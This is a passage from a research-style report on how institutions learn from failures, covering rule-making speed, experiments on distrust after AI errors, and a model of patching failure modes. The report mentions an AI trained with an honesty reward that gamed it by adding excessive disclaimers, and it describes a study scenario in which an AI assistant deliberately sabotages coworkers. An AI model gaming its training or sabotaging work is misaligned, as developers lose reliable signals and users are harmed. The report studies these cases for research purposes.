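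Having many rule-makers speeds up the first response but slows the adoption of rules that bind everyone. When hundreds of judges can each act alone, at least one is likely to act at once, so a table of first responses makes the legal profession look faster than it was. Manitoba's main trial court needed only 27 days to bind everyone who filed papers there. Florida's supreme court took three years, and New York's courts took roughly as long; *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule* (Black, 2026) compares the two. The Tenth Circuit took 42 months.

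When several bodies must agree, even the first response can be slow. ACGME's five member organisations put the 1992 requirements through seven extra sets of revisions, and two of them withheld approval until the wording on hours changed. ACGME became independent in 2002 and no longer needed their consent, which probably helped it finish the next version so quickly. But the threat of federal law was also new, so the two causes are hard to separate. Bell thought the council mainly wanted to keep the government out. In its own history, the council admits to a concern that doing nothing would look like ignoring the public.

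The stock exchanges show that having many rule-makers doesn't always slow a response. They agreed within twelve days, working with a regulator that could approve or reject the result. Schapiro also believed that differences between the exchanges' rules had made the crash worse, which gave them a reason to agree on a common rule.

China responded quickly mostly because the ministry already had its February notice on driver assistance. At the April meeting, officials explained the notice's requirements to nearly 60 industry representatives, according to a Reuters report in GDN Online. In the 18 days after the crash, the ministry only had to repeat and sharpen this existing rule. A new draft with stricter terms on recalls, marketing and driver monitoring came out in August, four and a half months after the crash, and was open for comment until September 15, CGTN (2025) reported. Regulators had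 no draft rules on door handles and started writing them after the March crash. Those rules were still not in force in October, when another Xiaomi driver died in a burning car (Bloomberg Law's *Xiaomi Driver Death Fuels China Push For New EV Door Design* (2025)).

Public consultation accounts for months of delay rather than years. The SEC's took ten days. New York took a year to go from proposing its limits on working hours to filing them, and California took about 20 months to go from a first draft of its vehicle regulations to adoption, though officials were also rewriting them in that time. Florida's supreme court did not wait for comments but still acted later than New York, because deciding to have a statewide rule took so long in Florida.

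Industry resistance fits the Zion case best, though it worked mainly outside the courts. The hospitals' lawsuit failed to stop New York's limits from starting on time, and opposition seems to have mattered more in other states. By 1989 five other states had considered similar limits, according to Synapse's *This Date in UCSF History* (1989), and California was studying what they would cost. None of the five adopted them. A professor of surgery told the newspaper that for critical decisions "people snap up and start thinking pretty fast". The opposition may have been as much about cost as about such beliefs, since one survey put the extra staffing in New York at more than $358 million. The exchanges, by contrast, wrote the circuit breaker themselves, and a five-minute pause cost them little.

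Technology companies were less successful at delaying California's SB 243 than at weakening it, if they caused the removal of its outside audits. Response time doesn't measure that kind of resistance, because a legislature can pass a law quickly by removing whatever people object to.

### Missing and unfinished cases

Most of these cases became well known partly because a response followed. Richards and colleagues found tagged responses to only about one in twenty AI incidents, so a table built from a random sample would be mostly empty. Tessa's row is the closest to what most rows in that table would look like.

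Leaving out unfinished responses also makes rule-making look faster than it is. New York, Florida and the Tenth Circuit took 34, 36 and 42 months to adopt their rules on AI in court papers, an average of about 37. Pennsylvania was still considering a rule in November 2026, 41 months after the *Times* story, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pennsylvania may require lawyers, other court filers to verify AI-generated citations* (2026). Even if Pennsylvania had adopted one the next day, the average would have risen to 38, and every state that adopts a rule later will raise it further.

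An average time to adoption leaves out states that never adopt a rule. A better measure would be the share of all states that had a rule after one, two and three years, because it also counts states without one.

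## What do people and organisations learn from a single failure?

After a famous AI failure, people may think less of AI in general, start to check its work more carefully, or both. Psychologists have mostly studied opinions, by telling people that one AI system failed and then asking them about a different one. Several use the term *spillover* for a change in how people judge other AI systems after one fails. The best statistics on how failures change people's work come from doctors, airlines, railways and rocket launches, and they concern failures that did not involve AI.

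### From one algorithm to another

Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, received 56 hours of home care a week from Arkansas. In 2016 the state used an algorithm to recalculate her needs, and her care fell to 32 hours. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) had 205 people read a news article about the case online. Some read the true story, and the others read that a person had made the cut. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to get the same calculations wrong in Kentucky.

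On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.32 for the second algorithm and 4.84 for the second person, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. If you picked one reader from each group at random, the one who had read about the algorithm would give the higher rating about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

The gap was almost the same among 300 people chosen to match the US population and among 202 people with a background in technology. Longoni and colleagues ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants in all, and registered their plans before collecting data. Most of the studies concerned government services, such as unemployment benefits and fraud checks.

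Their explanation is that people see algorithms as all alike. In one study, 502 participants rated how much the algorithms, or the people, in such jobs resembled one another. The average was 5.60 for algorithms and 4.46 for people, and this difference statistically accounted for about 70% of the gap in expected errors. Participants who scored higher on a 16-question test on AI generalised just as much, so ignorance of the technology is probably not the cause.

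A later study gives stronger support because the researchers changed the belief themselves, telling some participants that states hire different contractors and that the resulting algorithms have very little in common. These participants rated a second algorithm at 4.64 and a second person at 4.45, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gap also disappeared when participants learned that a person would make the final decision after seeing the algorithm's calculation.

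The distrust could discourage people from seeking help they need. In a sample of 299 people, those who had read about a failed algorithm were somewhat less willing to apply for disability benefits in a state that used an algorithm. However, the participants only imagined needing the money, and someone who really needed it might apply anyway.

These studies compare algorithms with people, but every participant read about a failure, so the studies cannot show how far the Arkansas story changed anyone's opinion. Some participants may already have expected algorithms to make more mistakes. Longoni and colleagues reply that a general dislike of algorithms would not have disappeared when they described the algorithms as different from one another. This is a good argument that dislike isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't show how much the story changed opinions.

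Generalising from one system to another is also sometimes correct. Lawyers who read in 2023 that ChatGPT had invented cases were right to conclude that rival chatbots might do the same. Chatbots have more in common than the software used by US agencies, which buy it from different companies or write it themselves. An error in Arkansas's software is therefore only weak evidence of one in Kentucky's.

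### Replications and a rival explanation

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea again in four experiments, each in a different setting. In *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, they report that people consistently generalised AI errors more widely than comparable human errors. But they offer a different explanation, which is that participants seemed to think AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes.

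Older research fits this explanation. After seeing an algorithm give bad advice, people tend to lose more confidence in it than they would in a human adviser, a pattern called algorithm aversion. Longoni and colleagues cite a study in which this did not happen when the algorithm could learn. The two explanations are compatible, but they suggest different ways to limit spillover. A company could explain how its product differs if people think all AI is alike, but it would do better to show that it has corrected earlier errors if they think AI cannot learn.

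Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) found in *One Bad Apple* that participants who saw one algorithm perform poorly were then less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) added the comparison that the benefits studies lacked. Participants read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and this disrupted everyone else's work. In the other, it installed ordinary software and nothing went wrong. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant's whole group was to behave immorally.

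| Group that participants rated | After ordinary behaviour | After sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first study) | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants (first study) | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general (second study) | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general (second study) | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In the first study, with about 720 participants, one bad assistant damaged the reputation of its group whether it was a chatbot or a person. The damage was greater for chatbots, but the difference could have been due to chance. In the second study, with 684 participants, sabotage by an AI made people think worse of AIs in general, while sabotage by a human left their view of humans in general almost unchanged.

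The double standard therefore depends on which groups the researchers compare. People may know little about human assistants, who are a narrow category, but everyone has met enough humans to have a settled opinion of them. The second study also gave the assistant a name, Ezal, and asked every participant about both AIs and humans, so it is hard to say which change made the difference. Participants' opinion of AIs also fell further partly because it started higher, and even after the sabotage they thought AIs less likely than humans to behave immorally.

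Sabotage is also an unusual kind of AI failure. People may judge it differently from an unintentional mistake, such as the errors ChatGPT made in a lawyer's case.

A good experience with one AI system may change people's views of other AI less than a bad one does. Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025), in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, ran an experiment in April 2023 with 220 people, many of whom had never used a chatbot. A short conversation made participants less afraid of that chatbot and of AI in familiar areas such as medicine. It did not reduce their fear of AI in more abstract areas or make them more hopeful about what AI could do for society. But nobody in this study saw a failure, and the questions differed from those in the other experiments, so it is only weak evidence that bad experiences have wider effects.

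### Errors that no person would make

Some errors damage trust more than other, equally serious ones. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue that people judge AI as they would another person. If someone fails an easy sum, we reasonably doubt that they can do a hard one. The same inference can be wrong for AI, because what is easy for people is not always easy for a machine.

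Researchers compared ChatGPT 3.5 with people on 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly and the average person 67%, and ChatGPT's errors were unrelated to how hard people found a problem. The researchers asked 911 participants to predict whether ChatGPT would solve a given problem, showed them its result on another one, and asked again. Participants lowered their expectations more after ChatGPT failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one, although both failures were equally informative.

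A second experiment showed about 900 current or expecting parents real wrong answers from Dewey, a chatbot that gives advice to parents. Each parent saw either a more reasonable or a less reasonable kind of error. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, an answer about where to install the seat is more reasonable than one about the best brand of baby food. Both answers are equally useless, but a person might misunderstand the question in the first way.

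The strange errors reduced trust in the chatbot Dewey 75% more than the reasonable ones did. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen strange errors chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second went on to use Dewey. These were about six and fifteen people, so the result for real use is much less certain. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so the parents who turned away gave up a good source of advice.

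This may help explain why *Mata* became so famous. Lawyers often misread cases, but one who made up six judgments would be either dishonest or very ill, so anyone who judged ChatGPT by human standards would have found the error shocking. A subtly wrong summary of a real case can harm a client just as much, but it looks like a mistake a tired lawyer might make.

Judging AI like a person can also produce too much trust. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, 117 people repeatedly chose whether to give a mathematics problem to an AI or to a person, and saw whether their choice succeeded. The best policy was to give the AI only the problems that people find hard. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a person, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". People who saw it solve hard problems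 apparently assumed that it would solve easy ones too.

A newer experiment found less of this effect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw an AI tool make ten attempts to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants could then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

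Participants bid an average of 27 cents after seeing one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Those who saw the AI fail on simple diagrams lowered their opinion of its performance more than those who saw it fail on complex ones, but they lowered their bids by only one or two cents more, which could easily be chance.

The number of errors also affected the bids less than it should have. If the tool's past success rate had continued, a chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents after one error in ten and 25 cents after five. The bids fell by only 6 cents, rather than the 20 cents this difference would justify. Participants had to write the instructions for the tool themselves, so those who bid low after one error may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool's.

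The way participants learned about the errors may explain why strange ones mattered less here. They also saw the tool's successes and a summary of how often it had failed. Readers of a news story about one AI failure usually learn nothing about the thousands of answers that were fine, so the strangeness of the error is most of the evidence they have about the tool. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but a researcher could by adding the success rate to some copies of the same story.

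### Learning from one's own use

People who use AI every day could learn from their own experience instead of relying on news stories, provided they find out when the AI is wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. Participants answered 30 questions, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and could change their answers. Some assistants argued for the right answer in each of the early conversations, and others argued for the wrong one every time.

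When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned whom to trust. They followed the helpful assistants 67% of the time and the unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the assistants that had always been wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, no less often than the helpful ones did. Participants' trust started high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. In another experiment, they trusted AI advisers more than human ones.

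Each question had only two options, and people in an earlier test had answered just 47% of the questions correctly, so participants could rarely spot a wrong answer unaided. A lawyer can do better by looking a case up. But if the lawyer, the opponent and the judge all fail to check it, the lawyer gets no feedback and may come to trust the chatbot more. A famous failure may then be the lawyer's only sign that anything is wrong.

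People's experience with an AI on one task also affects how much they trust it on another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Its accuracy differed between the tasks. Participants whose final estimate of its accuracy on one task was 10 points higher started the next task with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Their opinion partly carried over, even though a tool that is good at grammar may be bad at planning a trip.

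Within each task, participants changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as much as the evidence justified. This seems to conflict with the idea that people overreact to AI errors, but the experiments measured different things. Biswas and colleagues' participants saw a long series of mostly undramatic results, while readers in the benefits studies saw one vivid story about serious harm. People may well overreact to a vivid failure and still adjust too little to a long record.

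### When a professional was involved

Most well-known AI failures in the professions involve both a machine and a person who relied on it. People seem to direct much of their distrust at the person. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 participants judged a technician who had worked with AI support. When the technician failed, participants trusted the technician less, but their trust in the AI did not fall by a statistically significant amount. A sample of that size could have missed a small fall.

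Judgements of legal fault show a similar pattern. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 mock jurors to divide the fault for accidents involving generative AI. At first, 36% assigned some of it to the AI itself. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be legally at fault, and the jurors had to reassign its share. They often gave some of it to the person using the AI, or even to the victim.

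These findings suggest another reason why *Mata* was a less effective warning to other lawyers than people expected. The judge punished two lawyers and their firm, and it was easy to see the case as a story about careless people. A lawyer who saw it that way and did not feel careless had no reason to work differently. The experiments did not test this, because no participant was asked what they would change about their own work.

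### Doctors after a bad outcome

Medical records show what professionals did differently after a failure. Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues (2006) studied Ontario doctors who treated atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. Warfarin reduces the risk of stroke by preventing blood clots, but it can cause dangerous bleeding. The researchers identified doctors whose patient had a major bleed while taking warfarin, then compared similar patients whom the same doctor had treated before and after the bleed.

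The odds that a patient received warfarin were 21% lower after the bleed. A doctor who had given the drug to half of such patients would give it to about 44% afterwards. The true reduction in the odds could be anything from almost zero to 38%. The researchers compared each doctor with their own earlier practice, so differences between cautious and bold doctors cannot explain the result.

The study also looked at doctors whose patients had a stroke while not taking warfarin. These doctors had some reason to prescribe it more often, but there was no clear sign that they did. A stroke without warfarin can look like bad luck, even when the drug might have prevented it, whereas a bleed on warfarin follows from something the doctor did. Doctors already knew that warfarin causes bleeding, so they could learn little about the next patient's risk from one more case.

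In a 2021 study, Manasvini Singh found a similar reaction in delivery rooms. Singh used records of more than 86,000 births attended by 231 doctors at two academic hospitals over 21 years. When a patient had complications during a caesarean, her doctor was 3.4% more likely to switch to a vaginal delivery for the next patient. Doctors were also more likely to switch to a caesarean after a difficult vaginal birth.

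The effect is small, but one patient's complications are a poor guide to what the next patient needs. In The Conversation's *People use mental shortcuts to make difficult decisions*, Singh describes a doctor who performs a caesarean because the previous patient bled heavily, even if the new patient doesn't need one. In a UMass Amherst article, Singh warns that switching delivery methods after a complication has no guaranteed benefit and that the wrong method can do lasting harm to mother and child. The doctors were highly trained and had strong reasons to decide well. Li and Colby (2021) point out in *Physicians’ flawed heuristics in the delivery room* that doctors must combine a lot of complex, changing information in such cases, which may make a simple rule attractive.

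In both studies, doctors became less likely to use a treatment or delivery method after a patient came to harm with it. In the warfarin study, harm to patients who had not been given the drug had no clear effect on prescribing. If professionals react to AI in the same way, a hospital would probably switch off sepsis software that caused an injury, but might not install such software after a patient died for lack of it. The medical studies don't establish this, since they concern familiar treatments and harm to a doctor's own patient. A news story about harm to another professional's client is less painful and might have a weaker effect.

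### Airlines, railways, rockets and drug companies

An organisation can do more after a failure than one doctor can. It can investigate, rewrite its procedures and retrain its staff. To try to find out whether this works, researchers have counted what went wrong later.

*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) studied accidents and less serious incidents at US commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997. It counted an airline as having learned if its rate of accidents and incidents fell, after allowing for other influences on safety. Airlines generally improved more when their earlier problems had a mixture of causes. Haunschild and Sullivan argue that varied problems force a company to search more deeply, while similar ones make it easier to settle for a simple answer such as blaming the pilot. Specialist airlines were the main ones to benefit. Airlines with a broader range of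 business learned more from other companies' experience and from general improvements in technology.

If the same holds for professions, lawyers may learn less from hundreds of nearly identical cases of fabricated citations than from a smaller, more varied set of AI errors. The comparison is speculative because an airline, unlike a profession, is a single organisation with safety staff. Airlines could also draw on official accident investigations, which most AI failures lack.

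Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, studied large US freight railways from 1975 to 2001. They measured learning by the cost of a railway's accidents. A railway whose accident rate was close to the level it aimed for learned mostly from its own experience. When the rate was far above or below that level, the railway benefited less from its own experience and more from that of other railways.

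This could be one reason consultants and newspapers did not learn from the lawyers. As long as their own work seemed about as reliable as usual, they had little reason to study another profession's mistake. The railways, however, were learning from companies in the same business, and learning across professions is probably harder.

In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) analysed attempts around the world to launch rockets into orbit, and measured learning by whether an organisation's later launches succeeded. Organisations improved more after failures than after successes, and the benefit of a failure faded more slowly. This result may apply only to the few AI errors that become well-known failures, because a failed launch is expensive and impossible to overlook, while many AI errors cost little and go unnoticed.

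A serious error makes an organisation more careful, but only for a time. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) studied drug companies, using later errors to measure learning. After a serious error, a company paid more attention to safety and its record improved. Its attention then drifted back to other aims, such as developing new products, and it began to forget what it had learned. A count taken soon after a famous failure could therefore make the lesson look more lasting than it is.

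In all four studies, improvement after an accident may have causes other than learning. An organisation with an unusually bad year will tend to have a better one next, even if it changes nothing, because part of the bad year was chance. Regulators may also step in after a serious accident, and their orders may cause the improvement. The researchers used statistical controls to separate learning from other causes, but they could not assign accidents at random.

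More importantly for AI, these measures combine repeats of an earlier failure with new kinds of failure. Suppose an airline has ten accidents in one period, four of them caused by ice on the wings. It buys better de-icing equipment and has six accidents in the next period. Its accident rate has fallen by 40%, but it is safer only against ice. Another airline might also go from ten accidents to six by training its crews to speak up about any problem they notice. The totals would be the same, but only the second airline would have prepared for new kinds of failure.

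### Wide distrust, narrow precautions

Distrust of AI after a failure appears to spread more widely than precautions do. In experiments, people who read about one system's failure expected more errors from a second algorithm than from a second person, and sabotage by one AI made people think worse of AIs in general. Most of this evidence comes from people rating imaginary systems minutes after reading a short text. It doesn't show how long the distrust lasts or whether it changes what people do at work.

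Researchers partly have to infer whether distrust spreads *too* widely from one system to another, because measuring this would require knowing how similar the two systems were and how often the second one failed. Dreyfuss and Raux came closest to measuring it. They knew ChatGPT's record on the problems and could show that people drew the wrong conclusion from it.

The evidence that precautions spread too narrowly is weaker. The fake references that academics and consultants published after *Mata* show that a warning can fail to spread, but not how often it does. The warfarin study, which comes closest to a measurement, found that doctors changed their prescribing after one kind of harm but found no clear change after the opposite kind, though both involved the same decision about the same drug.

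An experiment could test the two patterns together. Researchers would give half of a group of lawyers an article about *Mata* and the other half an unrelated article. Every lawyer would then review an AI-written brief containing an invented case, a missed deadline and a real case with the wrong holding. If the article helped lawyers catch only the invented case, they had learned a narrow lesson from it. The researchers could also ask the lawyers how far they trusted several other AI products, and repeat the test with new briefs a year later to see what they had forgotten. None of the experiments described here did anything like this.

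Wide distrust might sometimes be useful, depending on whether it leads people to check AI or to avoid it. A nurse who hears that one hospital's chatbot gave dangerous advice may wrongly conclude that all AI is alike, but if the nurse then double-checks every AI tool on the ward, they may catch errors that nobody has reported yet. A lawyer who gives up chatbots after reading about *Mata* won't file a case that a chatbot invented for them, but may still sign a brief that a junior colleague wrote with one. The spillover experiments mostly measured people's expectations and willingness to use a service, not whether they checked it.

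## When does fixing failures one at a time make a system safer?

Fixing each failure after it happens works well when a few common faults cause most of the failures, but badly when the failures come from a huge number of rare faults. The same repair work can therefore help one system much more than another that fails equally often today.

### A model of patching

Suppose a fleet of automated vehicles has a fixed set of failure modes. Mode *i* occurs at random, at an average rate of pᵢ per mile, and engineers remove it for good as soon as it occurs once. The chance that it has not yet occurred after *n* miles is exp(−pᵢn), where exp is the exponential function. A mode that has not occurred still adds its full rate to the total, and one that has occurred adds nothing. On average, then, mode *i* adds pᵢ·exp(−pᵢn). Summing over all the modes gives the expected failure rate after *n* miles:

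R(n) = Σ pᵢ·exp(−pᵢn)

The table applies this formula to three fleets that all start at one failure per 10,000 miles. The first has ten failure modes, each occurring once per 100,000 miles. The second has 100,000 modes, each occurring once per billion miles. The third gets half its failures from five of the common modes and half from 50,000 of the rare ones.

| Miles driven | Ten common modes | 100,000 rare modes | Mixture |
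|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 per 10,000 miles |
| 100,000 | 1 per 27,000 | 1 per 10,001 | 1 per 14,600 |
| 1 million | 1 per 220 million | 1 per 10,010 | 1 per 20,000 |
| 10 million | Almost none | 1 per 10,100 | 1 per 20,200 |
| 1 billion | Almost none | 1 per 27,000 | 1 per 54,000 |

After a million miles, engineers have almost certainly removed all ten common failure modes. The expected rate is above zero only because there is about a 1 in 2,200 chance that one remains.

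The fleet with rare failure modes has about 100 failures over the same distance, nearly all of them different. Its engineers make about 100 repairs, ten times as many as the first fleet's engineers made, but 99,900 modes remain and the failure rate has fallen by only 0.1%. Halving that rate would take 50,000 repairs over 693 million miles. A long list of completed repairs is therefore poor evidence that a system has become safe.

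Real systems are probably more like the mixture, whose failure rate halves in the first million miles and then falls by only 1% over the next nine million. Anyone who judged the repair work by its early results would expect far too much from later repairs.

The quantity pᵢ·exp(−pᵢn) is largest when pᵢ equals 1/n, so after a million miles the modes that matter most are those that occur about once per million miles. Engineers have probably removed the more common ones, and each rarer one adds little. No single mode can add more than about 0.37/n to the expected failure rate. If engineers knew that a fleet had only ten modes, they could expect less than one failure per 270,000 miles after a million miles, whatever the individual rates were. But nobody knows how many modes there are on an open road, and for 100,000 modes the same limit is one failure per 27 miles, which is too loose to be useful.

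### The heavy tail

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, presented almost the same arithmetic at a NASA workshop in his slides *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018). In his example, a vehicle meets one unsafe "surprise" per million miles and drives a billion test miles, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world. If there are 100 possible surprises, the vehicle meets each about ten times, and with luck engineers fix them all. If there are 100,000, it meets 1% of them, and fixing those improves the rate to one surprise per 1.01 million miles. For comparison, Waymo had driven about 270 million driverless miles by June 2026.

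Koopman suspected that real driving is closer to the second case. A distribution has a *heavy tail* when rare events are so numerous that together they make up a large share of the total. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, he warns that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety through a simple "drive/fail/fix" process.

The rare events can look ordinary. In a more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign with a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole. Pedestrians, poles and stop signs are all familiar to the software. At the fixed sign, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross if necessary and then go. For the road worker, it should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow".

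When failures come from interactions between parts, there can be far too many to fix one by one. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an online essay, describes a hypothetical car with 100 subsystems, any six of which can interact to cause a problem, and puts the number of places where something could go wrong at a trillion. That figure counts the same six subsystems many times in different orders, but there are still about 1.2 billion distinct sets of six.

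But as one reader replied, a large number of possible failures does not make them likely. R(n) depends on the rate of each failure mode as well as the number of modes. A billion rare interactions could add up to one failure per century of driving or one per day, so the heavy-tail claim needs evidence from the road. Koopman argues that robotaxi companies have in effect conceded the claim by employing remote assistants to help cars that get stuck. Companies may have other reasons to employ them, though, and Waymo's low reported injury rate suggests that a fleet can be safer than human drivers on average while many rare faults remain.

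Another reader pointed out that large technology companies build complex software by releasing it with bugs and fixing them as they come up. The essay's author agreed but replied that this software is still full of bugs, which people tolerate because they rarely kill anyone. Both are right. The mixed fleet's rate of one failure per 20,000 miles would be excellent if each failure were a wrong turn and terrible if each were a fatal crash. Whether patching is enough depends on how low the failure rate has to be, as well as on the shape of the tail.

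R(n) also counts every failure equally. If the rarest failures do the most harm, removing the common ones reduces harm by less than it reduces the count. The essay describes an insurer that learns to prevent each kind of big fire after paying for it. The once-a-year fires soon stop, but the once-a-century fires remain because they have different causes, and the insurer now gets fewer warnings. In the essay, the expected losses are infinite, which readers rightly called unrealistic because insurers cap what they pay, but the argument still holds if rare fires account for a large part of the losses.

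Engineers can also miss a heavy tail by judging hazards separately. Koopman and Widen (2024) write in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that carmakers usually list hazards, analyse each one and reduce it until it no longer poses an unreasonable risk. ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in car electronics, does not explicitly require them to add up the risk of the whole vehicle. In the fleet with rare modes, each hazard occurs only once per billion miles and might pass such a review, but together the hazards cause a failure every 10,000 miles.

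### Estimating what is still unseen

Engineers don't know the rate of each kind of failure, but they can estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. That chance is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of failures seen. The statistician I. J. Good published this method, now called the *Good–Turing estimate*, in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, his wartime colleague in codebreaking.

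Suppose a fleet drives a million miles with unchanged software and has 50 failures. Twenty involve closed lanes, twelve school buses, eight dark traffic lights and four flooded roads. The other six are each of a kind seen only once. The estimate is 6/50, so about 12% of the next failures should be of a new kind. If engineers fixed all ten kinds seen so far, they could expect about six failures per million miles instead of 50. This figure is rough because it rests on only six failures.

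The method works because it estimates R(n). If nobody fixes anything, the chance of seeing mode *i* exactly once in *n* miles is pᵢn·exp(−pᵢn). Adding this up over all modes gives the expected number seen exactly once, which equals n·R(n). The number of modes seen once, divided by the miles driven, therefore estimates the failure rate that would remain after engineers fixed every mode they had seen.

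This estimate can distinguish two fleets that fail equally often. Over a million miles with unchanged software, each of the ten common modes in the first fleet would occur about ten times and probably none would occur exactly once, so the estimate would be zero. In the fleet with rare modes, nearly every failure would be the only one of its kind, so the estimate would be close to 100%.

The software has to stay the same while engineers collect the data. If they fix each failure mode when it first appears, none can appear twice and the estimate is always 100%. Nobody should let a deadly fault recur just to count it, so the method is better suited to near misses, simulations and tests with an attentive safety driver.

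The estimate also depends on how the engineers sort failures into kinds. If they divided the 20 closed-lane failures into twelve road layouts, eight of which appeared only once, the number of kinds seen only once would rise from six to 14 and the estimate from 12% to 28%. If they instead grouped the six one-off failures as "unusual situations", the estimate would fall to zero. The cars would be equally dangerous in all three cases, but a company that wants reassuring figures has a reason to use broad categories.

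For this purpose, failures should count as one kind if a single repair removes them all, and engineers may not know whether it does until they have tried it. Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones after an update meant to stop them, so "closed lanes" probably covered more than one kind of failure. Likewise, a court that put all bad citations into one category would not notice if lawyers switched from inventing cases to misdescribing real ones.

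### When repairs are imperfect

The model assumes that someone notices every failure and that every repair works. If each occurrence of a failure instead has a chance *s* of leading to a successful repair, the expected rate becomes Σ pᵢ·exp(−s·pᵢn), as if the fleet had driven only *s* times as far. If half the repairs work, the fleet with ten common modes reaches one failure per 1.5 million miles after a million miles, compared with one per 220 million if every repair works. Even with half the repairs failing, the rate is about 150 times lower than at the start, because a common failure soon recurs and engineers can try again.

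Repeated attempts don't help if they all fail for the same reason. Koopman cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects the cause is software that learns the whole driving task at once, which can make it hard to find the data that would correct one bad behaviour. A failure that nobody recognises as a failure also has an *s* of zero, however often it happens.

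Repairs can also create faults. Suppose each repair introduces new failures that occur, on average, once per 100 million miles. Removing a mode that occurs once per 100,000 miles would still prevent 1,000 times as many failures as the repair introduces. But removing a mode that occurs once per billion miles would introduce ten times as many failures as it prevents, so the fleet with rare modes would become slightly more dangerous with every repair. Its engineers would do better to leave rare, minor faults alone, or to test each repair more thoroughly before releasing it.

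The same thing can happen when a developer trains an AI model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a reward meant to encourage honesty, which a model exploited by adding excessive disclaimers. After seeing this and other signs that the model was gaming its training, Anthropic threw away three days of training and changed the tasks.

A changing world adds new failure modes even if every repair is perfect, and expanding to a new city can add many at once. In the model, each new mode causes one failure before engineers remove it, so the long-run failure rate equals the rate at which new modes arrive. If new road layouts, vehicles and local customs add one mode for every 50,000 miles the fleet drives, the fleet will settle at one failure per 50,000 miles. Faster repairs after the first failure cannot lower this rate. Engineers would have to find some of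 the new modes before they cause a failure, or build software in which change creates fewer new modes.

A general fix can be made before every failure mode has appeared. If one change halved the rate of every failure, achieving the same reduction by patching would take about 70,000 miles in the fleet with ten common modes and 693 million miles in the fleet with rare modes.

Koopman's team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones. Engineers could patch such a system by adding pictures of the raincoat that confused it, but adding many scenes of wet streets and roadworks would probably also help in situations nobody had tested.

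In his 2018 slides, Koopman recommends another general fix, pairing the complex driving software with a simpler, conventional program called a checker. The checker triggers a safety response when the vehicle leaves a set of safe limits, whatever fault was responsible. But a checker that relies on the same mistaken view of the road as the driving software may not detect the problem, and Koopman considers perception the hardest part to verify.

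Remote assistants can also help with many unfamiliar situations, but only if the car detects that it needs help and the assistant understands the scene in time. Machine learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, so a car may not request help when it most needs it.

### What three AI developers did

The table classifies how Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded to their own failures. A temporary halt means the developer stops an activity while looking for a lasting fix.

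| Response | Type | Failures it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Google blocks the "gorilla" label, 2015 | Patch | One insulting label |
| OpenAI edits ChatGPT's standing instructions, 2025 | Patch | Some of the flattery |
| OpenAI restores the earlier GPT-4o, 2025 | Temporary halt to an upgrade | Every fault the update introduced |
| OpenAI adds tests for flattery, 2025 | Patch to the launch process | Flattery in later models |
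| OpenAI lets behaviour problems block a launch, 2025 | General fix | Whatever testers notice and take seriously |
| Anthropic turns off live internet access in internal evaluations, 2026 | Temporary halt | Any harm to outside websites from those evaluations |

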